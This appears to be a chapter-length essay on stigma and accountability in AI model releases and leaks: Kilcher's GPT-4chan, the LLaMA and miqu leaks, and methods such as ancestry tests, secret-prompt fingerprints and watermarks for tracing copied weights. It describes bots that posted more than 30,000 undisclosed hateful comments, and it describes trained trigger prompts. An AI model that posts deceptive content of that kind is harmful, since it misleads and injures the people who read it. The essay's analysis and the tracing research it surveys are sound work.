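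Kilcher also published the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He released code for running it on a server but withheld the code for the bots. In the documentation, he warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

### How Hugging Face came to block it

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian researcher in medical AI, publicly alerted Hugging Face on the day the video came out. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, note that the company had no content policy for such a case and no moderation department like those of the large social networks.

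Hugging Face's staff debated the model publicly in a discussion called *Decision to Post*, which Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, had started on the model's page. The chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but explained that the company had decided to keep the model, provided that its page carried clear warnings and visitors could no longer try it in their browsers. He thought researchers could learn from comparing it with other models and might use it to study the darker parts of the web.

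Users replied that this removed the lesser danger. Someone typing into a web page could produce one nasty post at a time, whereas someone with the weights could automate thousands, as Kilcher had just done. Fortune (2022) reports that on 7 June Delangue announced a hastily finished "gate", a feature that restricts who may download a model. Soon afterwards the company blocked downloads altogether. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, the company's final reason was that it had found no licence or gate that could ensure people used the model only for research.

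Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before he released the model. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who wrote the fullest account of the affair for The Gradient (2022), quotes a Hugging Face employee who confirmed this and thought, in hindsight, that they should have asked Kilcher to wait until the gate was ready. Delangue was referring to the bots when he said the company would probably have discouraged Kilcher if he had asked. Because Hugging Face knew about the release in advance, it is hard to treat the upload itself as a flagrant breach of the community's rules.

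### The statement of condemnation

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two Stanford professors, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". It had 360 signatories by 5 July, including Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning; Joelle Pineau, a managing director at Meta AI; Kurenkov; and two of the five researchers who had published the 4chan archive.

The signatories called Kilcher's deployment of the model "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and wrote: "His actions deserve censure. He undermines the responsible practice of AI science." They objected that he had deceived readers by posting more than 30,000 hateful comments without disclosing that a bot wrote them, on a board that others had linked to white-supremacist violence. They accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect it, but thought Kilcher's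 use of the bot failed "any test of reasonableness".

Kilcher's critics could not point to a rule he had broken. They began their statement by regretting that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly. A month earlier, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, had made the same complaint about releases and proposed a board to review researchers' requests for access to large models. At least three reviewers would weigh each proposal's merit and its plan for managing risks, and the developer would then decide whether to grant access. Such a board would hardly have affected Kilcher, because it depended on developers willing to control access, and he started from a model anybody could download.

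Of the four steps from an act to blame, only recognising the act as a violation was difficult here, because the signatories had to declare the norm while condemning the breach. Biologists were in a stronger position when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited babies. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*, which discusses Reich's case for professional norms in AI, recalls that He Jiankui lost his job and was sentenced to prison, and presents peer norms as an effective deterrent where the law is weak. But his punishment came from an employer and a court, whereas Liang, Reich and the other signatories could only express disapproval.

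The statement is also weaker evidence of a stigma on releasing weights than it may appear. Its title and main argument concern the bots. It mentions the release in passing, in connection with Kilcher's description of it as a prank, and does not argue that publishing the weights would have been wrong even if the bots had never run. Oakden-Rayner did argue this, and wanted researchers to apply for access, describe their work and sign an agreement, as they already do for some medical data.

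### Kilcher's defence and the replies to it

Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He argued that readers of /pol/ expected bots and vile language, so his posts had changed nothing for them. He repeatedly asked his critics for one concrete instance of harm that the model had caused and older models, or even a simple program with a list of swear words, could not have, but none of them produced one.

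Several critics thought this was the wrong thing to ask for. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, compared the release to throwing fuel cards over a prison wall, which is obviously foolish even if no parolee has started a fire yet. Another critic compared it to air pollution, which harms people even though nobody can trace a particular cancer to one chimney. These replies are persuasive about risk, but they do not address Kilcher's narrower point that people could already do the same harm with other models. Kurenkov answered that Kilcher had made it easier, because someone who could program but knew little about AI no longer had to train anything.

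The argument over the bots was more one-sided. Oakden-Rayner pointed out that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed people, probably including teenagers, to hateful material without their consent. Kilcher replied that this was YouTube, not research. That explains why he had not asked an ethics board, but it doesn't justify giving 4chan's users less protection.

Kilcher also claimed a scientific result, because GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, because they had learned the misconceptions from their training data. Further training of almost any kind could make a model forget some of them and raise its score towards chance, and he suggested that training on random text would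 have raised it even more. Kilcher replied that he had meant to expose a flaw in the test, but Kurenkov could not find anywhere he had said this publicly.

### A divided audience

Many people enjoyed the project. Kilcher announced it to machine learning enthusiasts in the Reddit thread *This is the worst AI ever*, where most replies were jokes or praise. Kurenkov found that commenters on Hacker News were also generally positive, while those on Hugging Face and the forum LessWrong were mostly critical. By mid-June the video had about 143,000 views and 6,600 likes. Liking a video takes less thought than signing a public statement, but the likes came from the people whose approval a YouTuber depends on.

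Some people defended the release on principle. One Hugging Face user objected that "a model is a tool", and a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that if he used GPT-4chan to hurt someone, he alone would be responsible. Others disapproved of both what Kilcher had done and the response. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment but saw "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" in a letter condemning one independent researcher, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*.

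After criticising Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic and hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. A researcher who saw those messages had a reason to stay silent about the next such release.

Being identified can benefit a releaser as well as hurt him. Suppose a release is worth 10 to its maker in itself, the disapproval of researchers subtracts 30, and the attention of amused viewers adds 25. Being identified then lowers his gain by only 5, and he still ends up with 5. An anonymous releaser avoids the loss of 30 but also forgoes most of the 25. Kurenkov read the messages on Kilcher's public chat server and concluded that Kilcher had to some extent expected AI ethics researchers to be angry. That expectation did not restrain him, and their disapproval may have been part of the attraction of making a provocative video.

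### Kilcher's later standing

There is little sign that the censure did lasting damage to Kilcher's career. In November 2026 his Hugging Face profile listed him as a member of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot, and included a research paper from 2023. It also included a "totally-harmless-model", last updated in August 2022, whose name looks like a joke at his critics' expense. An unsigned profile on the website Prometheus Root calls his channel "close to required viewing" and lists GPT-4chan under controversies.

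This evidence is weak because it would not show whether people chose not to invite him or quietly declined to work with him, and nobody seems to have looked into either. There is also no evidence that he ran such bots again. He may have taken the criticism seriously, or he may not have wanted to repeat a joke that everyone had heard.

### The weights after the block

People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed access. On 7 June, the day Delangue announced the gate, a user uploaded a copy to the Internet Archive, a public online library, and announced it in the discussion on the model's page. The archive's entry, *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), credits Kilcher as the creator, although he did not upload it. Somebody added a second, more compact copy on 13 June. Text-generation-webui, a program that runs language models, has instructions for the model titled *GPT-4chan*.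 A 2024 version still explained how to install it and said that users would have to download it from somewhere other than Hugging Face.

The block therefore made the model harder to find but did not remove it from circulation. Even if every copy had vanished, a competent programmer could have trained a replacement, because the 4chan archive and GPT-J were both public. It is unknown how many people used the copies, or for what. No harassment campaign appears to have been publicly linked to them, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a hateful post doesn't show which model generated it.

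Knowing Kilcher's name made little difference to the block, because Hugging Face controlled the page and could have disabled it just as quickly if the uploader had been anonymous. His name mattered for the censure, but the censure did not restrain the people who copied the file. The statement did not mention them, even though one had openly announced the copy and said he thought the model should be allowed.

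### Later models trained on 4chan

No prominent successor to Kilcher's model appeared for about two and a half years. In early 2025 a developer who goes by v2ray released two larger models trained on 4chan posts, and wrote in *GPT4chan Series Release* that there had been no serious attempts for a long while after the original. The condemnation may have put people off, but the gap fits equally well with a lack of interest in repeating the joke, and v2ray does not mention the condemnation. Anyone could download the new models, but their training data left out /pol/.

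frzr-labs did train another model, Yotsuba, on more than two million /pol/ threads, and describes it as an improved version of Kilcher's idea. It offers the weights case by case, and only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose credentials it can verify. Its terms forbid posting the model's output in public or showing it to anyone who has not consented, which would have ruled out Kilcher's experiment. frzr-labs also reports that the training lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by almost eight points, the opposite of Kilcher's result, though it started from a different model.

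Yotsuba's restrictions match what critics demanded in 2022. Its makers can enforce them partly because Hugging Face now offers gates, a feature it was already developing but rushed out for GPT-4chan. It is uncertain whether the censure influenced them, since they do not mention it either. The makers of both sets of later models used pseudonyms, so they had less reason than Kilcher to fear disgrace under their own names. They were still more careful than he had been with /pol/, which suggests that their own scruples or the platform's expectations mattered more to them than the risk of being identified.

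## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA

In March 2023, nine months after researchers condemned Kilcher by name, a 4chan user called "llamanon" leaked Meta's language model LLaMA, which was much more capable than Kilcher's model. Meta had offered LLaMA only to researchers it approved, but the leak made it available to everyone. Nobody has publicly identified llamanon. After the leak, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, spread the model under his own name, so his experience gives some idea of what llamanon would have faced if exposed.

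### From the announcement to the takedowns

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The model came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. To "prevent misuse", Meta allowed only non-commercial research and decided case by case who could download the model. Meta may not have looked closely at applicants. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* mentions numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without much questioning.

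About a week later, llamanon posted a torrent in a chatbot thread on 4chan's technology board. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday, 2 March, while The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* gives 3 March. An engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official version told The Verge that they matched.

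Somebody then opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. They proposed adding the torrent link in order to "save bandwidth", and included the form that applicants had to fill in, apparently to mock the approval process. A second pull request offered a torrent with an alternative set of weights.

*Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload the weights. His company had needed days to decide what it would tolerate with GPT-4chan, but this decision was easier because a copyright owner was complaining.

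Meta's public response was mild. The company said that some people "have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its way of releasing the model still balanced responsibility and openness. Joelle Pineau, who had signed the condemnation of Kilcher, made the same point about circumvention on Meta's behalf without accusing anyone by name. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the source of the leak.

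### The link in the torrent

Meta could probably have identified the leaker. Presser, who uses the name shawwn on GitHub, posted a transcript of an interview he gave The Verge on 6 March. In it, shawwn (2023) explains that he had started downloading the torrent but did not want to wait 16 hours for it to finish, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had included it by accident. It let him download the model from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second.

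Presser guessed that Meta created a separate link for each person it approved. If so, its staff could search their list for the one in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, and that Meta used such identifiers to track down leakers. Meta certainly learned which link had leaked, because it disabled the link within two hours of Presser publicising it.

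However, the link could lead only to the person Meta had sent it to, who may not have been llamanon. An approved researcher might have forwarded the link to a friend, or a thief might have found it in the researcher's email. Meta never sent Presser the link, yet he used it to download the model. If Meta's checks were as light as the Reddit comments suggest, the applicant may also have used a false name. Meta therefore had a strong lead, but the person it identified could plausibly have denied leaking the model.

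There is no sign that Meta publicly named the leaker, or that a court, employer or university penalised anybody for the original leak. Meta may have traced the link and quietly refused that person access to later models, which outsiders would not have noticed. It had reasons not to accuse anyone publicly, since an accusation would have drawn attention to its vetting, might have named the wrong person, and could not have stopped the file from circulating.

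The public therefore knows as little about llamanon as about the Shadow Brokers, but probably for a different reason. Investigators never found enough evidence against the Shadow Brokers, whereas Meta had a good lead and published nothing. Better tracing methods, such as watermarks, expose a leaker to disgrace only if the custodian is willing to publish the result.

### What Presser did under his own name

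Presser announced the link on Twitter and published a script on GitHub that used it to download the model. At 2:43 a.m. US Central Time, he wrote in *llama-dl* that Meta had closed the link and that he was making his own copy. He was at a party with friends and went down to the basement to do it. By 3:58 a.m. he had uploaded all 235 gigabytes to a storage service that does not charge for downloads. Most storage services would have charged him thousands of dollars if many people had downloaded the copy. His announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

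In the project's introduction, shawwn warned readers that running scripts from the internet is generally unwise, but he offered to "stake my personal reputation" on the safety of this one. He signed the introduction with his full name, which helped him spread the model because an anonymous uploader has no reputation to stake.

Presser thought he was doing good. He said he wanted individual hackers to have the same tools as professional researchers, and he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. When people asked whether he would want strangers experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered, "No, but we're not there yet." He added that the torrent was not going away, so determined people could get the model without him. Because he believed all this, he had little guilt to hold him back.

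He conceded that using a link meant for somebody else might be illegal. But he thought that if Meta pursued people for using a model it advertised as open, it would damage its own reputation among AI researchers rather than theirs.

In a notice dated 20 March, an agent for Meta (2023) claimed that Presser's project infringed copyright and asked GitHub to remove the material and take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. GitHub applied the notice to his repository and all copies of it, 403 repositories in total. But there is no sign that Meta sued him, and a page on his GitHub account was still active in June 2024.

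The press treated Presser as an expert. The Verge quoted him on why the model mattered, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* cited his experiments with Star Trek characters to show what the model could do. No group of professors called for his censure, though hundreds of researchers had called for Kilcher's. Both men acted openly, so the difference must lie in what they did or in how people saw it. Kilcher had used bots to deceive people with hateful posts, while Presser had handed out a research tool that many people wanted. In the condition for restraint, Presser's chance of being identified (p) was 1, but the stigma (S) was too small for this to matter much.

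Llamanon may still have had something to fear. Whoever passed on Meta's link probably broke an agreement with Meta. Presser had never made such an agreement and was copying material that had already leaked. Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, a group that Presser had helped to start, told The Verge that disrespecting good-faith attempts to share technology would make it harder for people to release things. Researchers who hoped to receive Meta's next model had reason to resent the leaker, and an employer might have too. But 4chan users welcomed the leak, according to Analytics India Magazine.

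People who built on LLaMA seem to have worried more about the law than about disgrace. In *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, edmundronald asked for a torrent of a model derived from LLaMA. One person replied that a torrent existed but that they could not legally link to it there. Another suggested that a torrent would protect the model against a takedown by Meta. Some developers respected Meta's terms. Stanford researchers withheld the weights of Alpaca, their own version of LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta. Justine (2023), who worked on a popular program for running LLaMA, told new users to request access from Meta.

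### Criticism of Meta

Most public criticism targeted Meta. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish called its decision to share the models "a terrible idea" and predicted a flood of personalised spam. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta was in the worst possible position, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried that companies had an incentive to distribute models ever more widely while methods for assessing their safety lagged behind.

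After the NSA lost its tools, critics blamed the agency partly because they had no leaker to blame. That explanation works less well for LLaMA, because Presser's name was on the project and critics still focused on Meta. They seem to have thought that a company with lawyers and a release policy should have foreseen what individuals would do.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protected it. They also said Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks. As an example, they said LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while OpenAI's ChatGPT would refuse.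 They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead, and they requested answers by 15 June. They did not ask who leaked the model or mention Presser.

Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, saw the Senate letter as a veiled threat against everyone who develops open models. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, did not consider the release an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. He also observed that there were no "strong community norms about acceptable practice". Kilcher's critics had complained about the lack of such norms a year earlier,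 and it helps explain why so few people condemned the leak as a breach.

### One leak among a thousand holders

The senators' question about the number of researchers matters because a single leak is enough to make the model public. Suppose that 1,000 people have a file and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe the researchers Meta approved. The chance that nobody leaks the file is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, even though nearly everybody is trustworthy.

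| Number of holders | Chance of a leak if each has a 0.1% chance | Chance of a leak if each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Stigma works person by person, so it lowers the risk of a leak a great deal only if it affects almost everyone. If fear of disgrace cut the chance of leaking from 0.1% to 0.01% for 800 of the 1,000 holders, but had no effect on the other 200, who admire leakers, the overall risk would fall from 63% to 24%. Even if the 800 never leaked, the risk would still be 18%. To get it below 5%, the average holder's chance of leaking would have to be about one in 20,000.

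A custodian can also reduce the risk by giving the file to fewer people. As the table shows, sharing it with 100 people instead of 1,000 reduces the risk as much as making each of the 1,000 ten times more reliable. However, Meta shared the model so that researchers could study it, and fewer of them can do so if access is restricted in this way.

The calculation probably overstates the risk of a leak where holders influence one another. If colleagues in a laboratory tend to make the same choice, leaks cluster, and the chance that nobody leaks is higher than if each person had the same average chance of leaking but chose independently. But a leak also creates new holders. Once llamanon had posted the torrent, Meta's takedowns could have succeeded only if everyone who downloaded it had been willing not to share it.

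### What Meta released afterwards

Neither the leak nor the criticism made Meta more restrictive at first. Days after the leak, Meta said it would not give up its open research practices, according to *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* (Guzman, 2023). In July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, it released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. It continued to publish the weights of new versions up to Llama 4 in April 2025; *Llama (language model)* lists that version's licence and use policy. Since Meta dropped the kind of access restriction that llamanon had got around, it probably did not feel disgraced by the spread of its model.

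Meta became more restrictive in April 2026, when it withheld the weights of a new model, Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* describes a company investing in its own products and preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, which is a sufficient reason to stop giving models away. The same month, Meta promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* to publish its risk assessments and the reasons for its release decisions. The first assessment, *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. These steps were much closer to what the senators had asked for, but they came nearly three years after the senators' letter, so they are weak evidence that it had any effect.

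Meta then partly returned to open releases. In August it released a small model, Muse Glimmer, under a permissive licence. Zuckerberg published an accompanying essay that warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In September Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of its latest model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 15 October it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said this model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course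 with conditions*, 2026).

As of late 2026, Meta publishes the weights of strong models but keeps a more advanced one, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said that, for reasons of security and performance, it generally does not open its most advanced technology.

### Whether the leak did harm or good

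People who welcomed the leak can point to how quickly others built on it. Within weeks, one developer had the second-smallest version running on a laptop. Willison (2023) described a LLaMA-based chatbot that anyone could download as a 3.9-gigabyte file and run on an ordinary computer. Developers wrote the program llama.cpp to run LLaMA, but the code library it used soon supported an openly licensed model too, so the work also helped people who never used the leaked weights. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the leak, because approved researchers could have written many of the same tools.

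The harms reported in the first months are also hard to attribute to the leak. A software engineer turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, but he said he had obtained the model legitimately. Other people used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which is a minor harm. The senators' example of the son in trouble showed that LLaMA would help a swindler, but they cited no fraud in which anyone had used it.

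Just after the leak, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that there seemed to be no documented cases of the long-predicted wave of malicious use of language models. But a few days was too little time to judge LLaMA, and documented cases would understate the harm anyway, for the same reason as with GPT-4chan. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was building open models, gave a better reason to doubt that spammers would turn to LLaMA. He had helped create a widely used spam filter, and said that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages.

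The strongest evidence that the leak made little lasting difference is how soon other developers caught up. By June 2023 a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon. Manning considered it better than LLaMA and concluded that withholding LLaMA would not have slowed the spread of language models much. Llama 2 followed in July. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that by October 2026 Chinese companies had released more than 20 open-weight models better than anything comparable from the West, apart from two new American ones. The leak mainly gave the public a capable model a few months early, and people could very probably do the same good or harm with open models today if llamanon had never posted the torrent.

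This comparison leaves out the example the leak set. Clark was concerned about the direction companies were moving in, and Meta's decision to open Llama 2 to nearly everyone is consistent with that concern. But Meta had favoured openness before the leak, so it might have made the same choice without llamanon.

LLaMA's record also doesn't show that leaking a stronger model would be safe. Presser based his forecast on GPT-2, an OpenAI model that people called dangerous in 2019 and hardly anybody cared about four years later. He still thought that open experimentation might become dangerous within ten years. Meta now tests whether its advanced models could help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons before it releases them.

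## The 2024 Mistral leak and the tracing of copied weights

Meta never said publicly who had leaked LLaMA. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked in much the same way, and within days the company's chief executive explained where the leak came from. His explanation brought little disgrace on anyone, and he does not seem to have intended any.

### The model called miqu

Around 28 January, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face without saying who had made it. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests, and in one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

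Users tried to work out where the model came from. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on smaller computers. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, since the company had released an earlier one as a torrent. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

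Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", who had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly.

Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer, and he called the employee "over-enthusiastic", implying good intentions. He did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model, and commented on its page that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral had several reasons to be gentle. The model was old, a public accusation could have driven away a customer, and the leak was good publicity, which Mensch used to hint at better models to come.

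Mensch also did not explain how he had traced the leak. The watermark may have identified the customer, but only if Mistral had put a different mark in each customer's copy. If every copy had the same mark, it could show only that the file was Mistral's, and he must have learned which customer it came from in some other way, for example from the customer.

### The ethical complaint

One user did object, arguing in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, that the site should remove the model unless the uploader explained its origin. The user said that keeping it would show little respect for Mistral's contributions to open AI and set a dangerous precedent that might discourage other companies from sharing their work. Stella Biderman had made much the same argument about LLaMA.

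Nearly everyone who replied rejected the complaint. One wrote only "no". Several promised to upload the model again or share it as a torrent if Hugging Face took it down. Another, who said he was neither condemning nor condoning the leak, reminded the others that "LLaMA 2 wouldn't exist without the unauthorized leak of LLaMA 1".

That claim goes beyond the evidence, since Meta had favoured openness before LLaMA leaked. But people who believe it will see a leaker as someone who pushes companies to share more, which weakens the stigma whether or not the claim is true. The replies came from people who had sought out the leaked model, and Mistral's other customers may have taken a harsher view.

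One person replied that Hugging Face should consult Mistral before removing anything, because Mistral did not seem to care. Bystanders find it hard to condemn a breach of trust when the wronged company jokes about it. The employee may still have been punished privately, since Mistral knew who the employer was and nobody outside would have heard about a dismissal.

### What the weights can reveal

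Tracing a copied model involves three questions: which model the file descends from, which recipient's copy it was, and who uploaded it. An investigator can sometimes answer the first two from the weights alone, but not the third, because uploading a file does not change it.

| Method | What the owner does before sharing the model | What the investigator needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
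| Ancestry test | Nothing | The weights of both models | The two models are related |
| Secret-prompt fingerprint | Trains the model to give set answers to secret prompts | Only the suspect model's answers | The suspect model comes from the marked one |
| Recipient watermark | Puts a different mark in each copy | The weights, or in some designs only the answers | Whose copy it was |

The vocabulary is not settled. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) uses "fingerprint" only for features that a model has without anyone adding them, while other researchers use the word for secret answers that the owner has planted. If the owner plants different secret answers in each recipient's copy, the fingerprint serves as a watermark.

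### Tests of ancestry

A model's weights start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. Each layer contains many small computing units, and their order depends on the random starting numbers. The third unit in one model would therefore only by chance resemble the third unit in another model trained from scratch. But if somebody copies a model and trains it further, the units change a little and stay in the same order.

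Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their team included Percy Liang, who had helped to organise the condemnation of Kilcher. The test pairs each unit in one model with the unit it most resembles in the other, then checks whether the matched units come in the same order in both models. If a layer had five units, two unrelated models would match first with first, second with second and so on only once in 120 times (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). With ten units, the chance falls to about one in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from many layers.

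The test produces a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would look at least this similar by chance. An investigator can therefore choose the rate of false positives. If she calls two models related only when the p-value is below one in a million, she will wrongly link unrelated models about once in a million comparisons. This guarantee holds only if the owner trained its own model in one of the usual ways, but the investigator does not have to trust whoever made the suspect model.

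Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. Public records showed that 69 of the pairs were related, and the test identified all of them. It linked one of the models, Llemma, to its parent even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (fragments of words), more than a third as much text as its parent was originally trained on. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the test found no relationship between them.

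They then tried the test on miqu. The p-value for miqu and Llama 2 was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, while two unrelated models of the same size scored above 0.5. This supports Mensch's account of how Mistral made the model, but it does not show that Mistral made it, because anybody could have downloaded Llama 2 and trained it further. An investigator would need Mistral's original or the key to its watermark to establish that from the weights.

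The test also cannot distinguish a parent model from a sibling, so two models that both descend from Llama 2 look related even if neither developer ever saw the other's work. The p-values are exact only if nobody has disguised the file. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for files that might have been disguised. It also separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, but it has no mathematical guarantee.

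### Secret prompts with set answers

An ancestry test requires the weights, so it can't be used when the suspected copier keeps them on a private server and sells access to the model. The original model's owner can then only query the suspected copy, so it helps to have trained the original beforehand to give distinctive answers to certain questions.

An owner could train its model to complete the sentence "The best thing to grow against a shady wall is" with "rhubarb", where most models would suggest ivy or ferns. A suspicious service might answer "rhubarb" by coincidence, but if it also gives the planted answers to dozens of other secret prompts, it is almost certainly running the owner's model.

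Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, chose answers that were sensible but uncommon, taking each from the words just below the model's likeliest choices. Because they picked at random from k candidates and kept the choice secret, an unrelated model should give the planted answer at most 1/k of the time. If the owner tries M prompts and claims the model when more than m answers match, the probability of a false claim is at most

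exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, as in the paper's main experiments, an owner who tries 10 prompts and requires more than 6 matches could make a false claim up to 24% of the time. If the owner tries 100 prompts and requires more than 60 matches, the limit falls below one in a million. False claims should be much rarer than these worst-case limits, because the model gave the planted answers an average probability of only 1.4% before fingerprinting.

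It is therefore useful to plant many fingerprints, and Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with little loss of performance. After further training on a standard set of instructions, the model retained more fingerprints than it did with earlier designs.

The owner also needs many fingerprints because proving a case can use them up. Nasery and colleagues assume that once somebody has tested a fingerprint, it becomes public and therefore worthless. An intelligence agency has the same problem when it can prove who attacked only by publishing an intercept. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) proposes a less conspicuous signal, a statistical pattern in everything the model writes about one chosen subject.

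### A different mark for each recipient

To find out whose copy leaked, the owner must make the copies different before handing them out. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by changing a few weights so that they satisfy equations only the owner knows. In a simplified version, the owner might adjust recipient A's copy until its 12th weight plus its 907th equals its 3,310th. Recipient B's copy would satisfy a different equation. When a copy leaks, the owner checks which recipient's equations its weights satisfy.

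One equation could hold by luck, so Guo and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo mark 50 places in a model and require at least 30 to pass. If each place in an unmarked model had a one-in-ten chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least 30 would pass would be about six in a billion billion. The researchers report that their marks survived further training and compression in three small models from Meta, Microsoft and Google.

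Some newer models divide their work among many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, cite the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as reasons to develop a watermark for such models. They give each licensee a code, and the owner has a secret phrase for each position in it. The phrase makes the model use the expert that stands for the digit in that position. If licensee A has the code 2-0-3 and licensee B has 2-1-3, the owner can test a leaked copy with the second phrase. If it activates the expert for 1, the copy was B's.

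Liu and colleagues' standard code has 16 positions with four possible values each, enough for about 4.3 billion codes. The owner trains the 64 components once and can then assemble a new licensee's copy without any more training. In tests on five models, with up to 10,000 licensees, they identified the right licensee from the weights every time.

They could also read the code from a model's written answers alone. In each test, they read at least 98.8% of the positions correctly. Naming a licensee requires the whole code, which they recovered for 234 of 240 copies (97.5%). None of the five unmarked models produced a false positive.

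The marks mostly survived further training and compression. After 300 steps of further training, the researchers could still read at least 98% of the positions from the model's choice of experts. Because the training was so brief, this was a much weaker test than Llemma was for the ancestry method. After compression to four bits per weight, they recovered every code from the weights and at least 84% of the positions from the answers.

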